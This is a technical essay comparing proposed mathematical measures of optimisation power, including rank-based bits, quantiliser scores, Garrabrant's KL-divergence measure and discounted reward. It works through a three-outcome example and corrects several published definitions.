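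Armstrong tried two repairs. The first was to add a bit for the uncertainty, as entropy calculations do when a system is equally likely to be in either of two states. This would give the coin flip 3 bits, as much as getting the best outcome for certain. The second was to count every possible gamble as an outcome, with the baseline probability spread evenly over all of them. Getting the best outcome for certain is then a single point in a continuous space, so its baseline probability is zero and its score is infinite. If scores are still averaged, even a one in $10^{1000}$ chance of the best outcome scores higher than getting the second-best for certain. He concluded that no simple averaging rule works. That seems right if the average is supposed to respect the agent's preferences over gambles, which the ranking of outcomes doesn't include.

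Subtracting the baseline's own average would give an idle agent a score of zero, but the gamble would still score higher than the sure action, at 0.069 bits against −0.138. Altair has suggested a measure of this kind, called "counterfactual optimisation". *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that the subtracted terms don't depend on the agent, so they can't change which agent scores highest.

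Another suggestion, from a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, does change the order. Expected bits resemble cross-entropy, the average surprise of an observer who expects one distribution when events follow another. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the distribution that the events follow. By analogy, the commenter suggested subtracting the score that an action would get if its own distribution were the baseline. The sure action's outcome is certain, so this score is 0 and the action still has 0.585 bits. The gamble scores 0.5 bits against itself, which leaves 0.292. The sure action now beats the gamble, and the baseline scores zero, as it should. However, the gamble still beats the baseline, even though the baseline has a higher expected utility. An action that always brings about the worst outcome also scores zero, the same as doing nothing.

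The choice of baseline matters more here than for single outcomes, because it can reverse the ranking of actions. Under the baseline in which doing nothing leads to the worst outcome 98% of the time, the sure action gets 5.64 bits and the gamble gets 3.32. Almost any other outcome now scores highly, which favours actions that reliably avoid the worst one.

### A reward, but not the agent's own

Once the baseline is fixed, each outcome has a fixed number of bits of optimisation power. If a programmer gave a program those bits as a reward at the end of each run, a program that maximised its expected reward would also maximise its expected optimisation power. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* draws this conclusion and presents it as a reason to doubt that the ordering-based idea of optimisation is much use, because if comparing agents requires numbers on outcomes anyway, one might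 as well start with a reward.

The conclusion is correct, but the reward whose expectation equals expected bits is usually not the reward the agent cares about. In the three-outcome example, an agent that maximised bits would take the gamble, against its own preferences.

The two can coincide. Suppose the baseline gives the worst outcome a probability of 7/8 and each of the others 1/16. The chance of doing at least as well as the middle outcome is then 1/8, or 3 bits, and the chance of the best outcome is 1/16, or 4 bits. The scores equal the utilities, 0, 3 and 4, so the sure action gets 3 bits and the gamble 2. In general, this requires the baseline chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome to shrink by the same factor for each extra unit of utility. Using inaction or random action as the baseline does not make that likely.

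The two measures agree on the best action when every action has a certain outcome and the baseline gives each outcome some probability, because a better outcome then always has more bits. Even when outcomes are uncertain, an action scores at least as high as another on both measures if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of the ranking. The measures can only disagree when an action does better at one level and worse at another, as the gamble does by giving up a sure 3 for a chance of 4.

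*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) rules out such disagreements by definition. Its optimiser starts from a baseline distribution and has a setting $k$ for its optimising power. At $k=0$ the distribution is unchanged. Raising $k$ must never lower the expected value of the optimiser's objective, and as $k$ grows without limit, the probability must concentrate on outcomes arbitrarily close to the best. Expected bits can't serve as $k$, because switching from the sure action to the gamble raises the bits from 0.585 to 0.792 but lowers expected utility from 3 to 2.

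One optimiser that does meet the definition multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by $e^{k\,u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is the outcome's utility, then scales the results to add to 1. In the three-outcome example, $k=1$ gives the outcomes probabilities of about 1%, 27% and 72%. Expected utility rises from 2.33 to 3.68, and expected bits from 0.72 to 1.30, because this process only moves probability up the ranking. But $k$ is a setting, and the same value may mean very different amounts of optimisation in different systems, because Cross and colleagues' definition also allows an optimiser that always selects the best outcome at any $k$ above zero.

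Altair responds to the problem by separating optimisation from agency. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimisation needs only an ordering of states, because a process such as natural selection moves a state up that ordering without comparing gambles. An agent has to compare gambles, so it also needs a utility function. Someone objected that an agent could avoid the comparison by mixing its options and picking at random, but then its choice would not depend on which gamble was better. On Altair's view, the rank-based score is suited to measuring where a system ended up, but there is no reason to expect its average to rank an agent's decisions well.

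### Comparing a policy with a quantiliser

In his original post, Yudkowsky suggested judging an action or plan with uncertain results by how improbably high its *expected utility* is compared with other possible plans, so he doesn't average bits either. Altair also treated expected utility as the critical quantity in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), where a commenter proposed dividing an option's gain over the average option by the standard deviation.

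Yudkowsky's suggestion puts the logarithm outside the average. This prevents the gamble from beating the sure action, but it can produce ties. Suppose the possible plans are three equally likely actions, each certain to lead to one of the three outcomes. Two of these actions have an expected utility of at least 3, so the sure action scores 0.585 bits. The same two are the only ones with an expected utility of at least 2, so the gamble also scores 0.585 bits.

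Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a finer comparison in 2020, based on quantilisers. A quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them, as measured by some base distribution. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, picks from the top 10%. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, had introduced quantilisers as a safer design than maximisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser tasked with winning money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. Hubinger instead used quantilisers to score a whole model. The score is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the fraction used by the quantiliser that performs as well as the model.

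Hubinger's post defines $q$ as the *smallest* fraction at which the quantiliser does at least as well as the model. This must be a slip. Narrowing the fraction never makes a quantiliser worse, so if one fraction is good enough, every smaller one is too. There would be no smallest, and any model that a quantiliser can match could claim as many bits as it liked. The definition needs the largest fraction:

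$$OP_{\text{quant}}(M)=-\log_2\,\max\{\,q : EU(Q_q)\ge EU(M)\,\},$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantiliser with fraction $q$ and $M$ is the model.

To apply this to the example, take the same three equally likely actions as the base distribution. The cut-off will usually fall in the middle of an action's share of the probability, so the definition has to say what happens there. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), actions that tie at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q=7/9$, the top fraction contains all of the best action's third, all of the middle action's third, and 1/9 from the worst action. Dividing each by 7/9 gives probabilities of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. The expected utility is therefore

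$$\tfrac37\times4+\tfrac37\times3+\tfrac17\times0=3,$$

which is exactly what the sure action achieves. Any larger fraction does worse, so the sure action scores $-\log_2(7/9)$, or about 0.363 bits. The gamble's expected utility of 2 is lower than that of a quantiliser with $q=1$, which simply draws from the base distribution and gets 7/3. The largest fraction that does at least as well as the gamble is therefore 1, and the gamble scores 0.

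| | Expected utility | Expected bits | Quantiliser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.723 | 0 |
| Sure action | 3 | 0.585 | 0.363 |
| Gamble | 2 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The quantiliser measure reverses the order that expected bits gave to the sure action and the gamble. It never ranks a policy above one with higher expected utility, because the only thing it uses about a policy is its expected utility. It doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, since doubling them all, or adding 10 to each, affects the model and the quantiliser alike. That suits Hubinger's purpose of finding out whether a way of building AI systems serves some goals better than others. Being in the top 1% of policies means the same thing for an easy goal as for a hard one, at least relative to the base distribution.

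The trade-off is that the score of a random mix of policies isn't generally the average of their scores. A policy with an expected utility of 3.5 scores 0.585 bits, and one with 4 scores 1.585. A policy that picks between them by a coin flip has an expected utility of 3.75 and scores 1.17, not the average of 1.085. The measure also gives the gamble the same score as the baseline, though the gamble is worse, because no fraction can exceed 1.

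Hubinger noticed a further problem when the best actions are tied. If the top 0.1% of actions all do equally well, quantilisers that draw from the top 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% have the same expected utility, and a perfect model matches all of them. Using one of the smaller fractions would make the model look much more optimised than it is. Using the largest gives 0.1%, or about 10 bits, but then no model can score higher on that goal. Hubinger's own solution was to consider only goals for which narrowing the fraction always improves the result. This excludes the three-outcome example, where every quantiliser with a fraction of one third or less always gets the best outcome. It would also exclude any goal with a finite list of actions, because once the fraction contains only the best of them, narrowing it further can't improve the result.

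### Inferring the number of options

Hubinger describes a $q$-quantiliser as roughly equivalent to drawing $1/q$ actions at random and keeping the best. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post had already considered a process that generates $N$ options at random and takes the best one, and asked which values of $N$ are most plausible given the option taken.

If utilities vary continuously and the chosen option is better than a fraction $F$ of the baseline, the likelihood of $N$ is $N F^{N-1}$. This is highest at $N=-1/\ln F$, which needn't be a whole number. A choice better than 99% of the baseline looks most like the best of about 99.5 options, which gives a score of $\log_2 99.5$, or about 6.64 bits. The rank-based score is also about 6.64 bits, so the two methods nearly agree for impressive results. They diverge for mediocre results. An option at the midpoint of the baseline scores 1 bit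 by rank but looks most like the best of 1.44 options, which is about half a bit.

For a short list of outcomes, the likelihood uses the chance that the best of $N$ draws is the observed outcome. Repeated runs of the sure action fit best with $N\approx1.44$. Repeated runs of the gamble, half of which end in the worst outcome, fit best with $N\approx0.77$, which is worse than a single random draw. So this method ranks the sure action above the gamble using only the order of the outcomes. It would do the same if the best outcome were worth 4,000, even though the gamble would then have far higher expected utility, so the two measures agree here only by coincidence.

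The fit is also poor. No value of $N$ makes the middle outcome come up much more than a third of the time, whereas the sure action produces it every time. An agent that reliably gets the second-best result isn't behaving like something that picks the best of a few random outcomes, and a single estimate of $N$ doesn't show this. The commenter expected few people to want to work with a whole likelihood function and suggested reporting the best estimate of $N$ along with its precision. But more runs of the sure action would make the estimate of 1.44 look more precise without making the model more accurate.

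## When a measure of optimisation reduces to expected utility

Rank-based scores ignore how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from Alex Mennen's comment on levin's universal score, one agent chooses 0.9 from options worth 0, 0.9 and 1, and another chooses 0.1 from options worth 0, 0.1 and 1. Both take the second-best of three options, so both score 0.585 bits, although the first gets 90% of the best available value and the second gets 10%.

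In reply, levin argued that the two agents optimise equally well and differ only in their payoffs. In a game without chance, any numbers in the right order represent the same preferences, so calling 0.9 close to 1 is meaningless. Mennen answered that an agent that knew exactly what each option would yield would have no reason to take the second-best, so an agent that falls short has probably misjudged the consequences. A small misjudgement can make 0.9 look better than 1, but only a large one can make 0.1 look better. Mennen's argument seems stronger, because agents choose under uncertainty. The sizes of the differences between payoffs then affect which choice is best, so a measure of how well an agent chose should include them.

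### Three attempts to include utilities

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to build utilities into the rank-based formula. The original score uses the share of the baseline's probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The new version uses the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes, with utility counted upwards from the worst outcome:

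$$OP_{\text{weighted}}(x)=-\log_2\frac{\sum_{y\succeq x}p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}.$$

Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves this score unchanged. In the three-outcome example, the baseline's expected utility is 7/3, and the best outcome contributes 4/3 of that total, so achieving it scores $-\log_2(4/7)$, or 0.807 bits. The outcome worth 3 scores 0, because it and the best outcome together contribute the whole 7/3. The second-worst outcome always scores 0, the same as the worst, because the worst contributes nothing to the total. Mennen's two agents therefore both score 0, so the formula can't distinguish the cases that make utilities seem necessary.

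The post rejects the formula for a different reason. Suppose someone adds to the list an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. The agent's situation hasn't changed, but $u_{\min}$ has, and the score for the outcome worth 3 rises from 0 to 0.583 bits. If the added outcome is terrible enough, every real outcome is about equally far above the worst, so the utilities cancel and the score approaches the original rank-based one, rather than falling as low as one likes, as the post argues. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all. Someone suggested counting utility from the status quo instead of the worst outcome, but the baseline's expected gain over itself is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

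Altair's proposal of 2012 starts from the rate at which expected utility changes. He wanted the score to be negative when expected utility falls. He also wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, because optimisers that improve themselves get better and better returns. The rate of change by itself doesn't do this, since a constant rate produces growth in a straight line. Altair therefore divided the rate by the size of the current expected utility. For a single step from a baseline $p$ to the distribution $p_a$ that an action produces, the equivalent is

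$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}u-\mathbb{E}_{p}u}{\left|\mathbb{E}_{p}u\right|},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p u$ is the expected utility under $p$. The sure action raises expected utility from 7/3 to 3 and scores 0.286. If we add 10 to every utility, the preferences stay the same, but the score drops to 0.054. If we subtract 2 instead, it rises to 2.

Altair's defence was that utility has a natural zero, the point at which an agent has no resources and can't do anything. He said nobody would put stubbing a toe at 1,000,000 units of utility and getting a car at 1,002,000. But having no resources doesn't correspond to any one level of utility. If a conservationist loses all her resources, the coral reef she cares about may still thrive or die. Altair himself found the absolute value in the formula ad hoc. A commenter also rejected the demand for exponential growth, arguing that such growth should require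 growing power.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility with bits in another way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to things it treats as likely, as Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". If a code is designed for a distribution $m$, describing outcome $x$ takes $-\log_2 m(x)$ bits. Wentworth's idea is to choose $m$ so that good outcomes get short descriptions. For a finite list of outcomes, one can set

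$$m(x)=\frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\mathbb{E}_{p_a}\log_2 m=\log_2 Z-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}u,$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the last term depends on the action. An agent that minimises the expected length of the description therefore also maximises expected utility. Builders who turn a pile of timber into a house, for example, shorten the description of the site in a code that treats houses as likely.

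With $\alpha=1$, the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. The average under the baseline is 2.31 bits, so the sure action saves 0.667 bits, which equals its gain in expected utility. With $\alpha=2$ it saves 1.333 bits. Wentworth points out that $\alpha$ can take any positive value without changing the agent's behaviour. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just extra units of utility, and rescaling the utilities rescales the bits too. One commenter thought that $\alpha$ might be a real property of systems that choose better options more often without always choosing the best, because it would then describe how big a difference has to be before the system responds to it. Two systems with the same preferences could then have different values of $\alpha$.

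### Six conditions on a measure

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (August 2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted a measure to have and worked out which measures have them all. A measure here is a function $OP(p,p_a,u)$ of the baseline $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that the action produces, and the utility function $u$.

| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
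|---|---|---|
| Continuity | $OP$ is continuous in $p$, $p_a$ and $u$ | Small changes to the inputs don't make the score jump |
| Scaling | $OP(p,p_a,\alpha u)=OP(p,p_a,u)$ for $\alpha>0$ | The unit of utility doesn't matter |
| Translation | $OP(p,p_a,u+\beta)=OP(p,p_a,u)$ | The zero of utility doesn't matter |
| Zero | $OP(p,p_a,u)=0$ if $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}u=\mathbb{E}_p u$ | Matching the baseline's expected utility earns nothing |
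| Strict monotonicity | $OP(p,p_a,u)>OP(p,p_b,u)$ if $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}u>\mathbb{E}_{p_b}u$ | Higher expected utility always scores higher |
| Convex-linearity | $OP(p,\lambda p_a+(1-\lambda)p_b,u)=\lambda\,OP(p,p_a,u)+(1-\lambda)\,OP(p,p_b,u)$ for $0\le\lambda\le1$ | A random mix of two actions scores the average of their scores |

They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't merely repeat expected utility. Their Proposition 1 suggests that this is hard to combine with the other six. A measure meets the six formal conditions exactly when it has the form

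$$OP(p,p_a,u)=k\,\left(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}u-\mathbb{E}_{p}u\right),$$

where $k$ is positive and may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. In other words, the score is the expectation of a rescaled utility function whose zero is at the baseline.

The proof begins with convex-linearity. Any distribution is a random mix of certain outcomes, so its score must be the average of the scores for getting those outcomes for certain. If $f(x)$ is the score for getting $x$ for certain, then

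$$OP(p,p_a,u)=\sum_x p_a(x)\,f(x).$$

Next, two distributions with the same expected utility must have the same score. Suppose that A and B have equal expected utility but A scores higher. Mix into B a tiny chance of the best outcome. B now has the higher expected utility, so strict monotonicity requires it to score higher than A. But a tiny change to the mix changes B's score only a little, which isn't enough to close the gap. (If B already gives the best outcome for certain, so does A, and one can mix a tiny chance of a worse outcome into A instead.)

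This determines $f$ almost completely. In the three-outcome example, the outcome worth 3 has the same expected utility as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of 4 and a 1/4 chance of 0. The two must have the same score, so

$$f(3)=\tfrac14 f(0)+\tfrac34 f(4).$$

The outcome worth 3 is therefore three quarters of the way from the worst to the best in score, just as it is in utility. The same argument works for any outcome on any list, so $f(x)=k\,u(x)+c$ for some constants $k$ and $c$, and strict monotonicity makes $k$ positive. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reach this step through von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The baseline must score zero, so $c=-k\,\mathbb{E}_p u$, which gives the formula. The scaling condition requires $k$ to halve when the utilities double, and the translation condition requires it to stay the same when they all shift by the same amount. Conversely, any formula of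 this kind meets all six conditions if $k$ varies continuously.

The result needs a small correction to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because otherwise no measure can meet the conditions. If an agent's utilities shrink gradually towards zero, the scaling condition keeps the score fixed. When the utilities reach zero, all outcomes are equally good, so the score must be zero. Continuity would then require the score to have been zero from the start, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

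### What the proposition leaves open

One natural choice for $k$ is 1 divided by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. In the three-outcome example the standard deviation is about 1.70, so the sure action scores (3 − 7/3)/1.70, or 0.392, and the gamble scores −0.196. Mennen's pair also come apart. If the baseline picks among the three options at random, the first agent scores 0.593 and the second −0.593, since an option worth 0.1 is worse than the average of a random choice. (This choice of $k$ breaks down when the baseline's utility is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero.)

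A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommended using the standard deviation as the scale for weak optimisers, and the largest possible gain for strong ones that get close to the best possible result. On the second scale, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain, a perfect result scores 1, the sure action scores 0.4, and Mennen's agents score 0.73 and −0.42. More broadly, the commenter advised giving up on bits, because they come from probabilities, and a utility function can attach values of any size to outcomes of any probability.

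For one agent with one baseline, $k$ is a constant that only sets the unit of measurement. When comparing agents with different goals, it also sets the exchange rate between their utilities. The proposition doesn't determine which exchange rate is right, and another commenter doubted that there could be a right one. If one of two identical agents has an easy goal and the other an impossible one, they might deserve the same score because they are equally capable, or the first might deserve a higher score because it succeeds. The reply was that the agent with the easy goal probably does have more optimisation power. That fits a measure of results, but someone who wanted a measure of ability would answer differently.

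MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the proposition as fairly strong evidence against finding an interesting measure that meets all six conditions, though they allowed that a subtle choice of $k$ might still produce one. They also considered giving up one of the conditions, and wondered whether utility functions were already the right concept, with nothing further to discover.

### Garrabrant's measure

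The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the baseline, regardless of anyone's goals. An agent's optimisation power is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. Any disturbance beyond that counts as wasted motion. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score for an action that does at least as well as the baseline is

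$$OP^{+}=\min_{p'}\left\{D(p\,\|\,p') : \mathbb{E}_{p'}u\ge\mathbb{E}_{p_a}u\right\}.$$

In the three-outcome example, the sure action has an expected utility of 3. Many distributions do as well, and the one closest to the baseline gives the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It leaves the middle outcome alone and moves a probability of 1/6 from the worst outcome to the best. The divergence is

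$$\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/6}+\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/3}+\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/2}\approx0.138\text{ bits}.$$

So the sure action scores 0.138 bits. Its own divergence from the baseline is infinite because it rules out two outcomes that the baseline allows, but nearly all of that divergence was unnecessary.

An action that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. Its size is the smallest disturbance of the *action's* distribution that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's:

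$$OP^{-}=\min_{p'}\left\{D(p_a\,\|\,p') : \mathbb{E}_{p'}u\ge\mathbb{E}_{p}u\right\}.$$

For the gamble, raising the chance of the best outcome from 1/2 to 7/12 is enough. This takes 0.020 bits, so the gamble scores −0.020.

The positive half of this measure already existed in the theory of multi-armed bandits, which studies how to choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Maillard, Munos and Stoltz (2011), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, call it $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$. Suppose one machine pays 0, 3 or 4 with equal chance and the best machine pays 3 on average. The player has to try the inferior machine often enough to be confident that its average isn't 3 or more. This takes more tries the closer its payouts are to those of some machine with such an average. Over a large number of rounds $T$, a strategy that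 does reasonably well on every problem of this kind must play the inferior machine about $\log_2 T/0.138$ times, which is 144 times in a million rounds.

Garrabrant's score therefore measures how easily someone could tell, from samples of the baseline, that the baseline isn't as good as what the agent achieved. This explains the odd fact that an agent that always gets the best outcome scores infinity. A single draw of any other outcome is enough to prove that the baseline doesn't always produce the best one.

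### Reversing the divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and using $D(p'\,\|\,p)$ instead removes the infinity. Getting the best outcome for certain then scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. The sure action scores 0.123 bits, and the closest distribution that does as well changes slightly, to probabilities of about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48.

The reversed score also indicates how unlikely a result would be under repeated draws from the baseline. Maillard and colleagues use a version of Sanov's lemma, which limits how often a sample looks very different from the distribution it comes from. Here, it implies that the average utility of $n$ independent draws from the baseline reaches 3 with probability at most $2^{-0.123n}$, or about one chance in 5,000 for 100 draws. The probability that all $n$ draws produce the best outcome is exactly $(1/3)^n$, or about $2^{-1.585n}$.

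Yudkowsky's score measures how improbable it is to do as well by chance in a single run. The reversed measure extends this to many runs, giving the improbability per run of doing as well *on average* by chance. This seems a better way to handle uncertain results than averaging bits, because the score can still be read as an improbability and the sure action scores higher than the gamble.

The measure has a drawback. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) uses the same quantity and proves that it is convex, so a mix of two policies can score less than the average of their scores. For example, suppose an agent secures the best outcome 40% of the time and otherwise leaves things to the baseline. The weighted average of the two scores is 0.634 bits, but the agent's expected utility is 3, so it scores only 0.123 bits.

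### A mistake below the baseline

In Proposition 2, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that Garrabrant's measure meets every formal condition except convex-linearity. Strict monotonicity holds above the baseline because the score depends only on the baseline and the expected utility achieved, and Maillard and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{K}_{\inf}$ strictly increases as the target rises above the average. The proof of Proposition 2 covers the case above the baseline in detail and treats the case below it as similar.

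But the case below the baseline is different, and strict monotonicity fails there. Compare two actions that both do worse than the baseline's 7/3:

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Expected utility | Closest distribution that reaches 7/3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | (2/9, 7/9, 0) | −0.047 |
| Action B | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.96 | (5/12, 0, 7/12) | −0.025 |

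Action A has the higher expected utility but the lower score. The same problem arises with the gamble, which has an expected utility of 2, the same as A's, but scores −0.020.

This is because the negative half of the measure starts from the action's own distribution, so the score depends on the spread of the results as well as their average. B's results are far apart, so moving a probability of about 0.09 from the worst outcome to the best is enough to raise the average to 7/3. A's results are closer together, so reaching the same average takes a larger change in the probabilities.

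One repair is to measure both positive and negative scores from the baseline. The size of a negative score is then the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as *badly* as the action. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention a similar measure of deliberate harm in a footnote. Statisticians already use such a two-sided construction. In *Asymptotic Optimality Theory of Confidence Intervals of the Mean*, Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja (2025) study intervals that extend above and below the observed average until the divergence reaches a set limit. They prove that, as samples grow and the permitted error rate shrinks, no well-behaved method gives narrower intervals.

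With this repair, A and the gamble both score −0.026 and B scores −0.033, so the order is right again. The score now depends only on the baseline and the expected utility achieved, whether that utility is above or below the baseline's. The same repair works for the reversed divergence, which gives the gamble a score of −0.027.

### Three senses of "reduces to"

If a run's return is its utility, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected reward. But a measure of optimisation might reduce to expected reward in three different senses:

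- *Same numbers.* The score is expected utility multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.
- *Same ranking.* The score puts policies in the same order as expected utility, though the gaps between them may differ.
- *Same form.* The score is the expectation of some number attached to each outcome, though that number may not be the agent's utility.

A measure with the same numbers as expected utility also has the same ranking and form. The main step in the proof of Proposition 1 shows the converse, that a measure with the same ranking and form must have the same numbers. So a measure that differs from expected utility by more than a change of scale must differ in ranking or form. Expected bits have the same form but a different ranking, while the repaired versions of Garrabrant's measure have the same ranking but a different form.

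The next table applies these distinctions to the measures discussed so far, using the three-outcome example with all outcomes equally likely under the baseline. The last column gives the strongest sense in which each measure reduces to expected utility when the baseline and utility function are fixed.

| Measure | Baseline | Sure action | Gamble | Best outcome for certain | Shares with expected utility |
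|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bits | 0.723 | 0.585 | 0.792 | 1.585 | Form |
| Expected bits, minus the action's score against itself | 0 | 0.585 | 0.292 | 1.585 | None of the three |
| Best of $N$ draws ($\log_2 N$) | 0 | 0.524 | −0.368 | ∞ | None of the three |
| Utility-weighted bits | 0.269 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.807 | Form |
| Rank of expected utility among three plans | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 | Ranking, with ties |
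| Quantiliser measure | 0 | 0.363 | 0 | 1.585 | Ranking, with ties below the baseline |
| Altair's relative gain | 0 | 0.286 | −0.143 | 0.714 | Numbers |
| Wentworth's bits saved, $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 0.667 | −0.333 | 1.667 | Numbers |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0 | 0.392 | −0.196 | 0.981 | Numbers |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0 | 0.138 | −0.020 | ∞ | Ranking, above the baseline only |
| Garrabrant's measure, repaired | 0 | 0.138 | −0.026 | ∞ | Ranking |
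| Reversed divergence, repaired | 0 | 0.123 | −0.027 | 1.585 | Ranking |

Reversed divergence is redundant as a goal because it ranks policies in the same order as expected utility. An agent that picks the policy with the highest reversed-divergence score also picks the one with the highest expected utility, so an observer couldn't tell which it was maximising. The measure may still be useful as a description, because it expresses the result in bits that don't depend on the scale of the utilities.

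Expected bits can serve as a reward in training, but the reversed-divergence score is not the expectation of any reward for single outcomes, because it is defined only for the whole distribution. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared this to having Shannon's entropy of a distribution without the information content of each event. They thought this was an acceptable drawback for anyone who didn't care about the analogy with information theory.

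### Objections to the conditions

A commenter questioned the conditions that tie the score to expected utility, using the example of someone who wants to maximise income and could either get a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so under strict monotonicity the robbery scores lower, even though it is surely harder to pull off. The condition looks wrong if optimisation power is about how difficult a result is to achieve.

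The reply granted that this was reasonable but defended the opposite intuition, that only useful optimisation deserves credit. On this view, someone who robs a bank without enjoying it or making much money hasn't done anything very impressive, however difficult it was. The disagreement seems to be about which goal to use. The robber would score highly if the goal was to get away with robbery, since that is improbable, but chose badly if the goal was income. A measure relative to a stated goal can give both answers, so the example doesn't show that strict monotonicity is wrong. It does show that a low score isn't evidence of low ability, because a very capable person may be pursuing a different goal.

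A deeper objection follows from Altair's view that optimisation needs only an ordering of states and that only agents need utilities. His examples include natural selection and gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts the network in whichever direction reduces the error.

On this view, expected bits are not defective for breaking the zero and monotonicity conditions, because those conditions were designed for agents. levin's reply to Mennen relied on a similar idea. The view is consistent as long as the systems are deterministic, and Altair says he works only with such systems.

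Someone suggested that weights might make sense even for a simple physical process. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like utilities. But the same person noted that the ball's typical behaviour would then define the goal by which we judge that behaviour. A ball that usually ended up in the small hole would count as preferring it and would look just as successful.

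## Discounted reward: adding up results over time

The measures so far score a single result, but most agents get results continually. A program that plays Tetris clears rows throughout the game, so scoring its play means combining the results of hundreds of moves into one number. Reinforcement learning does this with the discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay.

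### Why discount?

Discounting keeps the sum finite. If no reward is larger than $M$ in size, the return can't be larger than

$$M(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{M}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10 for rewards of up to 1 at $\gamma=0.9$. Without discounting, an endless run that earns 1 at every step and an endless run that earns 1 at every hundredth step both add up to infinity, so the total can't tell them apart.

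Van Roy also interprets the discount factor as a probability of survival. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. The agent receives the reward $t$ steps ahead only if the run continues $t$ times, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards in this run therefore equals the discounted sum in a run that never stops. The average length of the run is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$.

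Suppose the agent in the three-outcome example can have the outcome worth 3 now or the outcome worth 4 after a delay of $k$ steps. Waiting then amounts to a lottery that gives 4 with probability $\gamma^k$ and otherwise 0. As we know from the traveller example, 3 now is exactly as good as a 75% chance of 4, so the agent should wait if $\gamma^k$ is above 0.75. At $\gamma=0.9$ it waits for up to two steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ for up to 28. So changing the discount factor changes what the agent prefers, unlike changing the scale of a utility function.

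Sometimes there is no obvious value of $\gamma$ to choose. Van Roy's example is an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions a second and has to work well for years. One can instead let $\gamma$ approach 1 and use the average reward per step, but this average is unaffected by rewards that arrive only for a limited time. For example, every game of Tetris that ends has an average reward of zero, however many rows the player cleared. Van Roy proposes comparing averages first and breaking ties by how much the total reward exceeds what the average would predict.

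### Reward for reaching a goal

In the simplest use of discounting, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before or after. If it reaches the goal on its $T$-th action, its return is $\gamma^{T-1}$, so arriving sooner gives a higher return even though the reward is always 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, the return is 1 for arriving on the first action, 0.349 on the eleventh and 0.122 on the twenty-first.

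Maximising this return is different from minimising the average arrival time. A route that takes either one action or twenty-one, with equal chance, has an expected return of 0.561. A route that always takes seven actions has a return of 0.531, so the agent prefers the unreliable route, even though it takes eleven actions on average. A designer who wants to minimise the average time can instead give a reward of −1 for every action until the agent arrives, without discounting. But then any chance of never arriving makes the expected total minus infinity.

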